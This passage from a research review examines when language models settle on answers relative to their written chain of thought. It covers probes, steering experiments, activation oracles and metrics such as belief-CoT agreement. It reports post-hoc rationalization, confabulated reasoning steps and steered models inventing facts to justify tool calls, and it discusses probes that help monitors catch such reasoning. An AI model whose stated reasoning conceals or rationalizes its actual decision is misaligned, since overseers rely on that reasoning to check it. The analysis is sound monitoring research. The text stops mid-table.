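A trained readout could estimate how decided the model was from the hidden states at the last 12 tokens of reasoning. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured values, but a baseline that used only length already reached 0.64. The researchers could not reliably control the model's choice by changing these hidden states. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the hidden states at all 12 tokens with those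 from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

### Translating hidden states into sentences

Newer tools describe a hidden state in ordinary language. In principle, a researcher could apply such a tool at every token to see which answer the model favours. Researchers don't seem to have used these tools yet to find the point in a chain of thought at which the model settles on an answer.

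*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a copy of the model, called an oracle, to answer questions about hidden states. The researcher inserts the hidden states at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, then adds a question. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the training questions all have known answers and cover hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and the tokens just before or after the hidden state. Training on nearby tokens could make it harder to tell when the model settles on an answer, since the oracle may name an option because the model is about to mention it.

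*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no labelled questions. One model describes a hidden state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. The two train together on many hidden states and are scored on how closely the reconstruction matches the original (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). A description can score well without mentioning the answer if the answer makes up only a small part of the hidden state.

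Both tools can miss information in the hidden states or add information that isn't there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in which a concept is present in the hidden state but the oracle's output leaves it out. Added information may be harder to notice. An oracle is a full language model, so if the hidden states contain enough information about the question, it might solve the question itself, and its answer could be mistaken for the model's. To rule this out, a researcher could check how often the oracle predicts the final answer from the question's hidden states alone, and how well it predicts the model's answer on chains where that answer is wrong.

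## Answers readable before the first word of reasoning

In the limiting case, a readout finds the final answer in the hidden states of the prompt before the model has written any reasoning, so the commitment step is zero. All chains sampled for the same question start from identical hidden states, so the readout must make the same prediction for each. The best it can do is predict the answer the model reaches most often. If the model ends in "yes" on 60% of its runs, that prediction will be wrong for the other 40%.

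### One direction for yes and no

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers that could be read before the reasoning began. They studied five small instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but have no special training in long reasoning: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, a conclusion follows from its premises, an action is socially acceptable, or a sentence about sport is plausible. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

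They read the hidden state at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. For each task, they took 500 training questions, averaged the hidden states separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = mean hidden state before "yes" − mean hidden state before "no"

The score for a new question with hidden state h is the cosine of the angle between h and w:

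score = (h · w) ÷ (|h| × |w|)

The researchers call this a difference-of-means probe. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models, and the range of AUCs (also called AUROCs) for separating the questions a model answers "yes" from those it answers "no".

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.988–1.000 |
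| Social acceptability | 86% | 86% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sports plausibility | 72% | 82% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.688–0.878 |

Cox and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and task, which slightly inflates the AUCs. But the probe seems to track the model's own answer, not just the correct one. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67% of the anachronism questions when it reasoned, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that tracked only the correct answer couldn't have done so well unless most of the errors were unreadable outputs.

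The researchers conclude that early answers are easier to read on tasks where reasoning helps less. The averages support this only loosely. Reasoning helps almost as much on sports as on logical deduction, but the probe works much better on sports. Within logical deduction, the pattern reverses. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

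The probe may also miss answers the models could already give. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "..." and asked for the answer, the models changed their answers on 0–20% of the logical deduction questions they had got right. Two Qwen models never changed an answer in 50 attempts, although the probe's AUC for them was only about 0.7. These models may have worked out the answer during the few extra tokens, or the prompt may have held it in a form the probe couldn't read.

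### Steering along the answer direction

To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the hidden states at one layer while the model was writing:

new h = h + α × w

A positive α pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers applied this technique, called steering, to questions the model had answered correctly, and counted how often the answer flipped.

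A large enough push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, and a model that guesses at random on yes/no questions will change about half its answers. As a control, the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. These pushes also flipped answers, at rates that generally levelled off around 50%, but steering along w was more effective in every model and task. The difference was clearest in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

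The researchers highlight two kinds of faulty reasoning after a model's answer flips. In confabulation, the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. For example, a model steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

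The most common outcome combined both faults, which the researchers call hallucination. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, a language model acting as judge found 108 hallucinations, 47 confabulations and 40 cases of non-entailment. It found no fault in the other five, presumably by mistake. Hallucination became more common as the push grew stronger, so many flips may result as much from damaged reasoning as from a new answer. The coherent confabulations are better evidence that w carries meaning.

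Steering also continued through the tokens that state the final answer, so it could have changed the choice of "yes" or "no" at the end without altering anything the model had settled before reasoning. We would expect non-entailment in that case. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. Their experiment shows that the direction can influence answers, but not that the hidden state at the colon fixed them.

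### Deciding whether to call a tool

A model can also settle on an action before it reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models' choice between calling a tool, such as a weather lookup, and replying without one. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Linear probes on the last hidden state before the reasoning predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in the fourth.

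The researchers built their BFCL test from one set of requests that the available tools could handle and another that they couldn't. Part of this success may therefore come from the probe detecting whether a suitable tool was available, even if the model hadn't yet used that information to choose.

The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to near-perfect accuracy by the end. The researchers suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the drop may also occur because single-token readouts work poorly on the opening words of a chain, as with Tele-Lens. The decision the probes read before reasoning matched the one they read at the end more than 80% of the time, so reasoning may still change a substantial minority of choices.

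Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models along the difference between the average hidden state before tool calls and the average hidden state before other replies. They tested 100 held-out examples per direction. The table shows the percentage of choices that flipped at the strongest setting, with results for Qwen3-4B's non-reasoning mode in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call to no call | No call to tool call |
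|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 (18) | 62 (29) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 (20) | 53 (27) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

The abstract gives a range of 7–79%, although the lowest figure at this setting is 11%. A direction from an unrelated true/false task flipped no choices, even though it had a similar effect on the size of the hidden states, so the result doesn't look like general damage.

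Reasoning made Qwen3-4B easier to steer. One likely reason is that the researchers applied the steering at every generated token, so a longer chain of reasoning was steered more times. Any sentence altered by the steering also becomes part of the context for the text that follows.

In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool could set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it treated the volume control as a way to play the song in its reasoning, then set the volume to 100. Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed in such cases. On When2Call, they agreed on 58 of the 62 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify the call.

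When the researchers suppressed tool calls instead, the model often hesitated at length. In one case, it spent so long reasoning about whether "Pleasanton" needed a state name that it never made a call it would normally have made after five sentences. The intervention also lengthened the reasoning in many cases where the final choice didn't change.

### What reasoning adds to a forecast

Linear probes suit yes/no choices, but a forecaster may have to name a place, a person or a company. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used forced answering to study a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. For each question, they compared ten answers forced before any reasoning with ten that the model gave after reasoning.

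The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the 302 main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two less familiar sets. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 on the main set).

Reasoning mostly made the model surer of the answer it already favoured. It raised the probability of the leading candidate on about two thirds of questions, but raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and kept the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In the remaining 24% or so, the model apparently switched to a different wrong answer.

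The researchers also divided the questions into thirds by how widely the model's probability was spread over different forced answers:

| Spread of forced answers | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle group, but the gain is 4 points in both the middle and high groups. Each group has about 100 questions, so 4 points is only about four questions, too few to show where reasoning helps most. The three groups' gains average more than the overall figure of 1.9 points, so that figure must come from a somewhat different calculation.

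Even so, the spread helps save compute. Sarfati and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide from the forced answers whether the model should reason at all. This cut generated tokens by 30–47% and kept accuracy within about one point of full reasoning.

Reasoning may help unusually little in forecasting. The prompts often include news articles. When these mentioned the correct answer, a smaller version of the forecaster was right 86–94% of the time, compared with 26–33% when they didn't. A forecasting model needs to find a good candidate answer in the articles or recall one, and extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

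### Arithmetic that happens during the chain

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on problems that require calculation. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt show the model how to write out each step, first finding B = 5 and then A = 6.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum such as 2 + 3 appeared in both sets, so the probes couldn't memorise the results. They counted a value as available once a probe reached 90% accuracy.

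On problems like the example, probes on Qwen2.5-7B predicted the final answer with only 17.9% accuracy before the chain began, and nearly perfectly later. Five of the nine models tested had an accuracy of exactly 17.8% before the chain, which is what one would expect if their probes always guessed the most common digit. In general, the more calculations a value required, the less readable it was before the chain. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B across all five problem types:

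| Calculations needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy before the chain | 100% | 36–51% | 17–23% | 18% |

The model seems to do some one-step sums while reading the problem, but longer calculations during its written reasoning. In that reasoning, each value typically became readable only a few tokens before the model wrote it.

In a follow-up test, the examples in the prompt showed only final answers, without steps. Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of the same kind of problem, and the probe's accuracy before the output rose from 17.9% to 40.8%. The model can often do the whole calculation without writing it down, but apparently does less of it in advance when prompted to write out the steps. Low probe accuracy before the written reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer.

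Kudo and colleagues also tested which hidden states affect the answer by replacing some of them with states from a different problem. The final answer often changed to match the other problem when they replaced states in the later steps of the chain, but rarely when they replaced states in the original question. This shows that the model takes its answer from recent steps instead of returning to the question. Because the researchers kept the written steps fixed, the test can't show whether the early hidden states influenced the content of those steps.

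### What separates these cases

The amount of calculation a task requires explains much of the disagreement. Kudo and colleagues point out that a model can answer questions about sport from general knowledge, while logical deduction, on which Cox's probes did worst, resembles their own arithmetic tasks. Having only two possible answers isn't enough to make an answer readable early. The Parity and Cycle puzzles that Xu and colleagues used also have two, but the readout did no better than guessing until the model had worked through the steps.

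A yes/no format makes an existing answer easier to detect. In the sports task, "no" always means that a sentence is implausible, so the same direction can work for every question. When Cox and colleagues passed their directions through the models' output layers, some of the top words were concepts such as "impossible", though many of the top words for Gemma 2 2B looked unrelated to the task. In a general knowledge test such as MMLU, option B means something different in each question. This may be why Boppana and colleagues found little with single-token probes on MMLU, and why Han and colleagues found no detectable answer in its prompts, even though forced answering often reveals one.

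Training to reason may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Its early answers were harder to read on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Steering changed hardly more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on their written reasoning.

The steering failure could instead come from the method. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought it needed a different technique. They could still read its tool decisions before it reasoned, and they successfully steered two other reasoning models.

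### A decision or a first guess

In the anachronism task, an answer could be readable from the start and still be open to change. Removing the reasoning changed only 2–14% of the models' answers. But when Cox and colleagues replaced it with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer, 52–78% of answers changed. They describe the original answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the models would give them up when faced with a contrary argument.

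On social acceptability, false reasoning changed only 10–38% of answers, although the probe was just as accurate there. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to change a model's answer. It shows only how rarely the model's own reasoning leads to a different answer, whereas another model wrote the false reasoning specifically to mislead.

A similar pattern appears when models decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a model's usual decision was the same with and without reasoning for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where reasoning did change decisions, it tended to make a model more compliant or more cautious overall, but did not consistently improve its handling of both harmful and harmless requests.

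A model's first guess can be a useful warning if the model is likely to argue for it. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), researchers planted hints in prompts and trained probes to predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether it would argue for the hinted answer. A monitor could use these predictions to choose which chains of thought to check more closely, even if the model would sometimes have changed its answer later.

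A high AUC at the start doesn't establish a commitment step of zero, because the preference must also last through every later token. The steering experiments don't isolate the effect of the early state either. To do that, a researcher could alter only the hidden states of the prompt, let the model reason without further interference, and see whether the final answer changes.

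## Measuring the gap between the internal answer and the text

The gap depends as much on when the text gives the answer as on when the model settles on it, but researchers have put far more work into measuring when the model settles. To find where the answer appears in the text, they use a parser, a string match or a second language model, and the results can differ by many steps on the same chain of reasoning.

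### Finding the answer in the text

A parser searches the text for a fixed phrase. In Zhang and colleagues' templates, that phrase belongs only on the last line, so a match is almost certainly a real statement of the answer. The parser can still detect an answer late, as with the parity line it ignores, or miss it entirely. When the researchers let the model write more freely, the parser could read a smaller share of the outputs, and they could measure a lead only in those. If a model phrases its answer less predictably when it is unsure, this selection favours chains in which the model settled early.

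A string match tends to err in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues search everything written so far for the correct answer, or a normalised version of it, and treat the answer as stated from its first appearance. If the correct answer is B and the model writes "it can't be B, because the dates don't fit", the rule counts B as stated at that point, even if the model doesn't come back to B until 20 steps later.

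Correct reasoning chains often mention wrong candidates. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B 1,040 synthetic puzzles with several named candidates, and it solved about 1,026 of them. In 353 of the correct chains, the model named a wrong candidate before the right one, and in 883 it named a wrong candidate somewhere. A rule that took the first candidate named as the answer would therefore be wrong in at least a third of the correct chains. Searching only for the correct candidate avoids that error, but can still count an item in a list as a conclusion. When Han and colleagues needed to mark where the answer appeared in the text, they used its first mention in the chain's conclusion.

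Short numerical answers cause similar trouble because they appear in intermediate steps. In the MATH-500 problem described earlier, the minimum value, 16, already appears in the inequality, one step before the sentence that gives it as the minimum.

A language model used as a monitor can distinguish text that only mentions an answer from text that settles on it. Boppana and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the options and part of another model's chain of thought, and asked which final answer that model would most likely choose. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question and to treat listing or explaining options as neutral. It was to look for phrases that favour an option or rule one out, and to return "N/A" if there was no clear direction.

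The prompt also tells the monitor that "N/A" is better than guessing too early. This protects against false alarms, but it delays the monitor's first answer and so lengthens the measured lead. A monitor that ignores the instruction and works out the answer itself would shorten the lead. A probe has to pick one of four options, so it is right about 25% of the time even with no information about the answer. If "N/A" counts as wrong, a monitor that abstains at the same point scores zero, so part of the gap between their scores comes from the probe's guesses.

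### Agreement and timing gap

Li and colleagues turned the comparison into two numbers. They split each chain into steps and, at the end of each step t, record two yes-or-no values:

b(t) = 1 if the logit lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3, otherwise 0

c(t) = 1 if the correct answer has appeared in the text by step t, otherwise 0

Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA) is the share of steps at which the two values match. For a chain of T steps:

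BCA = (number of steps where b(t) = c(t)) ÷ T

The Convergence Timing Gap (CTG) is the number of steps by which the internal answer precedes the written one:

CTG = (step at which c becomes 1) − (step at which b becomes 1)

A positive gap means the readout found the answer first. Apart from tracking the correct answer, this is the lead measured in steps.

Suppose a chain has ten steps, the text states the answer at step 9, and the readout fires from step 2 onwards. The readout and text values match at step 1, where both are 0, and at steps 9 and 10, where both are 1, so the agreement is 3/10. The gap is 9 − 2 = 7 steps. The table shows other readouts for the same chain.

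| The readout fires | Agreement | Timing gap |
|---|---|---|
| From step 2 | 0.3 | 7 |
| From step 9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| From step 10 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Never | 0.8 | Undefined |

A readout that never detects anything has an agreement of 0.8, far higher than one that detects the answer seven steps early. High agreement can therefore mean that the text shows the answer as soon as the model settles on it, or that the readout doesn't work. Agreement also doesn't show whether the readout is early or late. If the readout stays on once it fires, agreement equals 1 − |gap| ÷ T, so a readout that detects the answer three steps before the text shows it gets the same score as one that detects it three steps after.

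A single stray mention of the correct option can make the gap look much smaller than it is. If the model names that option at step 3 only to reject it, the string match still sets c to 1 from that step on. If the readout fires from step 2, the agreement rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and the gap shrinks from seven steps to one, although the model has not changed.

The lens misses wrong answers, so both measures miss them too. Suppose a model settles on C at step 1, the correct answer is B, and B appears in neither the text nor the readout. Then b and c are 0 at every step, and agreement is a perfect 1.0, even though the written reasoning only appeared to work toward an answer the model had already chosen.

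### Nine models on seven benchmarks

Li and colleagues applied these measures to nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 3 27B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and three models of the same sizes that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5 and trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. All of them used greedy decoding. Averaged over the 63 combinations of model and benchmark, the agreement was 61.9%. The benchmarks differed much more than the models did:

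| Benchmark | What it tests | Mean agreement | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | Planning a path through a graph | 0.27 | 0.04–0.37 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, in a harder version of MMLU | 0.52 | 0.13–0.92 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 0.61 | 0.53–0.74 |
| PrOntoQA | Symbolic logic | 0.68 | 0.50–0.91 |
| BBH Logical Deduction | Putting objects in order | 0.72 | 0.49–0.87 |
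| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects | Following swaps | 0.75 | 0.51–0.90 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.70–0.81 |

To interpret 61.9%, we would need to know what a readout that never fires would score on the same chains, and the paper doesn't report this. When a model rarely reaches the correct answer, a readout for that answer has little to detect, so high agreement is almost automatic. This could explain Llama 3.1 8B's agreement of 0.78 on GPQA-Diamond, which therefore isn't good evidence that its reasoning faithfully tracks its answer. In a separate test of 40 GPQA-Diamond questions, the same model initially got none right, though that is well below guessing, so some of its answers were probably unreadable.

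The MMLU-Pro results are also odd because agreement is between 0.90 and 0.92 for four models and between 0.13 and 0.25 for the other five. Within Qwen2.5, it is 0.90 at 7 billion parameters, 0.19 at 14 billion and 0.90 at 32 billion. The low score at 14 billion probably arises because the lens or the string match behaves differently on that model's outputs, for example because of how the model formats an option. It is hard to believe that the model settles on its answers at such different times from the other two.

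Li and colleagues checked how much two of their choices matter:

- **Threshold.** Moving it anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed the mean agreement by less than 0.003, so the lens usually gives the correct answer a probability near zero or well above one half. But this check covers eight of the models and puts their mean at about 0.56, while the main results for the same eight average 0.63. The paper doesn't explain the difference.
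- **Steps.** An automatic rule split the chains into steps. On 350 chains, using human step boundaries instead changed the agreement by less than 0.02.

Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that their logit lens is conservative, because Patchscopes found answers that it missed. They also conclude that true agreement can only be higher than they report, which doesn't follow. In the ten-step example, missing the early answer gives an agreement of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.3. A missed answer lowers the measured agreement only when the answer has already appeared in the text.

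### Five kinds of mismatch

To describe the steps where text and readout disagree, Li and colleagues ran five detectors, which fired 168,302 times in all.

| Type | Share | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | 58.0% | The probability barely changes (by less than 0.02) during a mismatched step |
| Hidden reasoning | 19.9% | The probability changes sharply, but the text's answer status doesn't |
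| Contradictory states | 15.5% | The lens is confident while the text label disagrees |
| Silent error correction | 5.2% | A run of disagreement ends without any visible correction |
| Premature convergence | 1.4% | The internal answer is at least two steps ahead of the text |

The paper's main claim is that 58% of mismatches are confabulated steps, in which the model has already settled on its answer but keeps writing text that looks like deliberation. For example, in one chain from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a ProsQA question, the correct answer had a probability above 0.8 from step 1. The model still traced connections for more than 30 further steps, each of which changed the probability by less than 0.01.

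The detector counts a step as confabulated when the probability is flat and the text doesn't match the lens readout, even if the model hasn't settled on an answer. For example, if the text names the correct option early and the lens never picks it up, the probability stays flat at zero and every later step counts as confabulated, although the text is ahead of the readout.

This may be happening on a large scale. About 85% of the confabulated steps come from chains in which the internal answer was not at least two steps ahead of the text. On MMLU-Pro, the figure is 99.4% and the timing gap is negative, which by the paper's definition means that the text reached the answer first. Li and colleagues instead interpret the negative gap as a sign that models retrieve the answer before they write the reasoning.

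Gemma 3 27B is an extreme case because it compresses its output probabilities. As a result, three of the other detectors never fired, none of its chains showed premature convergence, and all 5,880 of its mismatches count as confabulated steps by default. Li and colleagues call this an artefact and show that the overall share falls only to 56.5% without the model. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma without the problem gave 58.1%. The share is therefore stable, but it counts flat steps, and it remains unclear how many of them come after the model has settled on an answer.

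A closer look at 314 chains with 1,704 confabulated steps better supports the paper's reading. The correct answer had a mean probability of 0.85 during these steps and was above 0.8 in two thirds of them. But this sample contains less than 2% of all the confabulated steps. Li and colleagues also stress that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but the definition nearly guarantees this, because a step counts as confabulated only if the probability moved by less than 0.02.

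The shares of the five types are hard to compare because a chain that commits early counts only once as premature convergence but can contain dozens of confabulated steps. The types also overlap. Across 12,004 chains, the severity of contradictory states and the severity of premature convergence had a correlation of 0.94, so the two are nearly the same measurement.

Li and colleagues also used three language models as judges to label 300 cases. The judges mostly agreed with one another, but their majority label matched the detectors' in only 24% of cases, and 82% of their labels were "premature convergence". Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a reader of the text alone can't see confabulated steps. But the judges also received summaries of the internal signals. They also gave one label to a whole chain, while the detectors label single steps, and this difference could explain much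 of the disagreement. Three human annotators, all co-authors of the paper, agreed with one another about as well as the judges did.

### What the agreement score tracks

Each DeepSeek model in the study has a Qwen2.5 counterpart of the same size and architecture, so the two can be compared to see what the training on reasoning changed. Compared with their counterparts, the DeepSeek models had mean agreement that was 0.005 lower at 7 billion parameters, 0.056 higher at 14 billion and 0.106 lower at 32 billion. Nearly all of the difference at 32 billion comes from MMLU-Pro, where the scores are suspect. Without that benchmark, the difference is 0.012.

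The mix of mismatches changed more clearly than the average agreement, which hardly changed once MMLU-Pro was left out. At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, and contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A monitor tuned to find idle text after a commitment might therefore do worse on the model trained to reason.

Agreement also tended to be lower where written reasoning helped most, but this result depends on one benchmark, ProsQA, which the models almost never solve without reasoning and solve more than 94% of the time with it. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between agreement and the accuracy gained from reasoning was −0.42. When ProsQA is excluded, it is +0.09. Li and colleagues interpret the negative correlation as a tension between how useful a chain is and how much it reveals.

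It is surprising that agreement is lowest on ProsQA. If a model can't solve these problems without writing, we wouldn't expect it to settle on the answer long before the text reaches it. The model might search internally while it writes the first steps, as Li and colleagues suggest. Or the string match might detect the answer too early, because a chain about paths through a graph is likely to name the destination along the way. Agreement can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't record whether the internal answer or the text came first.

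Another of the paper's checks points to the same weakness. The share of chains in which the lens detects the correct answer by the halfway point had almost no correlation with agreement (0.05). Agreement does capture something extra, as Li and colleagues conclude, but part of that is the timing of the string match. A score meant to reveal early commitment should correlate at least somewhat with how often models commit early.

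### Comparing the slopes of accuracy curves

Boppana and colleagues measure the gap over a whole benchmark instead of in each chain. At each point in the reasoning, they calculate how often the probe and the monitor correctly predict the model's final answer. This target avoids the blind spot for wrong answers. They smooth each accuracy curve with a quadratic fit, take its slope in every 5% of the chain, and average the difference:

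performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

If the text reveals the answer at the same pace as the model reaches it, the two curves rise together and the rate is near zero. If the probe is accurate from the start and only the monitor improves, the rate is high. The researchers repeated the calculation with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
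|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the slopes are per full chain, 0.417 means that the monitor gained roughly 42 percentage points more than the probe from the start to the end of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the contrast between recall questions and multi-step science questions is large whichever readout is used. For GPT-OSS-120B, it is only about a factor of two, so the model's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond still seems to lag meaningfully behind its internal answer.

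The rate measures how the gap changes, not how large it is. If a probe is 90% accurate throughout and the monitor stays at 20%, the text conceals the answer from beginning to end, but both slopes are zero and so is the rate. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond was 0.012, but Boppana and colleagues note that the probe was still somewhat more accurate than the monitor there.

The rate also depends on the monitor. A more cautious monitor starts lower and has more room to rise, which raises the rate without any change in the model. Because the rate is an average over all the questions, it can't show when the model settled on an answer in any particular chain.

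### Divergence between distributions

Yes-or-no labels discard a lot of information. A model that goes from 31% to 99% on an answer hasn't changed at all by the 0.3 threshold. Measures of divergence use the whole distribution over answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p is:

KL(p, q) = the sum over answers a of p(a) × log [ p(a) ÷ q(a) ]

It is zero when the two are identical, but it becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to an answer that p considers possible. It also changes if p and q trade places. The Jensen–Shannon divergence fixes both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m:

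JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

With natural logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69. If a model moves from p = 50% B and 50% C to q = 100% B, KL(p, q) is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) looks for the steps at which a model's answer shifts, in order to improve training. A reasoning step can be judged by branching the chain just before it, generating alternative endings and seeing how often they succeed, but this takes a lot of computation, and branches are wasted where the outcome is already settled. The method therefore forces an answer at up to 16 line breaks per chain, by adding "So the final answer is", and records the model's 20 most probable next tokens. A step's belief-shift score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions before and after it. Tokens missing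 from one of the two lists get half of that list's smallest probability, so that a token dropping out of the top 20 doesn't distort the score.

The score limits how much the forced answer can have moved. During a step, the probability of any one answer token can change by at most:

√(2 × score)

A score of 0.005 therefore rules out a change of more than 10 percentage points. But a model can get a high score by swapping one wrong answer for another, even if the probability of the correct answer stays the same.

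The score is also higher for sudden changes than for gradual ones. If a model choosing between A and B goes from 25% to 75% on B in one step, that step scores 0.13. If it makes the same change in five equal steps, each scores only about 0.005 or 0.006, so a gradual commitment could happen without any step standing out.

To test the idea, the researchers estimated how likely four models were to reach the correct answer from up to 128 points in each chain, using 16 free continuations per point. They then checked how well each method's ten best points reproduced the resulting curve. On both AIME and GPQA-Diamond, some version of the belief-shift method reproduced it best for every model. The other versions measure the shift from hidden states, using either the logit lens or a direction learned in advance.

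GPT-5.5 did nearly as well when it rated the importance of each step from the written chain alone. It matched the forced-answer and logit-lens versions on AIME, and on GPQA-Diamond its average error was 6.04, compared with 5.94–5.99 for the belief-shift methods. Much of the information about which steps affect the outcome is evidently in the text, at least for a strong reader.

These methods all compare one internal answer with the next. A high score shows that the model's preference moved at a step, but not whether the text revealed the move. Other work has the same limit. *EvalQReason* (2026) uses Kullback–Leibler, Jensen–Shannon and three other measures to compare each step with the next and with the final step. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compares the probability of the model's final answer after part of the chain with its probability after the whole chain. On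 average, this probability rose along the chain in nearly all the models, and the paper concludes from this that they were using their reasoning. But the average can rise even if the model settled on its answer at the start of many individual chains, and it doesn't show when a reader could have known the answer.

### What a comparison with the text would need

To calculate a divergence between a model's belief and its text at every token, a researcher needs a probability distribution over answers for both. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) observes that models argue for the best option but rarely say how likely the alternatives are. The text's distribution therefore has to come from a reader, such as a monitor that gives a probability for each option instead of a single prediction.

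Suppose the model's internal distribution has 90% on B and shares the rest equally among A, C and D, while a reader of the text gives each option 25%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.24. It would also be 0.24 if the two distributions were swapped, with the reader 90% confident in B and the model undecided. To show whether the model or the reader favors the final answer more strongly, the researcher would also have to report a signed difference, such as the internal probability of that answer minus the reader's, which is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 in the first case.

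The measurement also needs a rule for steps where the reader answers "N/A". Spreading the "N/A" evenly over the options, as in this example, treats a lack of evidence as a belief that all the options are equally likely. Leaving those steps out would remove the part of the chain where the gap is probably largest.

The monitor's own knowledge is harder to control for. If a monitor assigns answer B 80% probability from the question alone, its forecast at token 60 is little evidence of what the text reveals. One control would be to record the monitor's distribution over answers before it is given any reasoning, then measure how far the reasoning shifts it. On easy recall questions, where models seem to settle earliest, a capable monitor will often predict the answer from the question alone, so the text has little room to change its forecast.

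## Thresholds, change points and the statistics of a first step

A readout produces a curve, and a researcher needs a rule for deciding from that curve when the model settled on an answer. Suppose the researcher forces an answer at ten points in the model's reasoning and records each answer's entropy, which is low when the model is confident. Readings below 0.5 count as low.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
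|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
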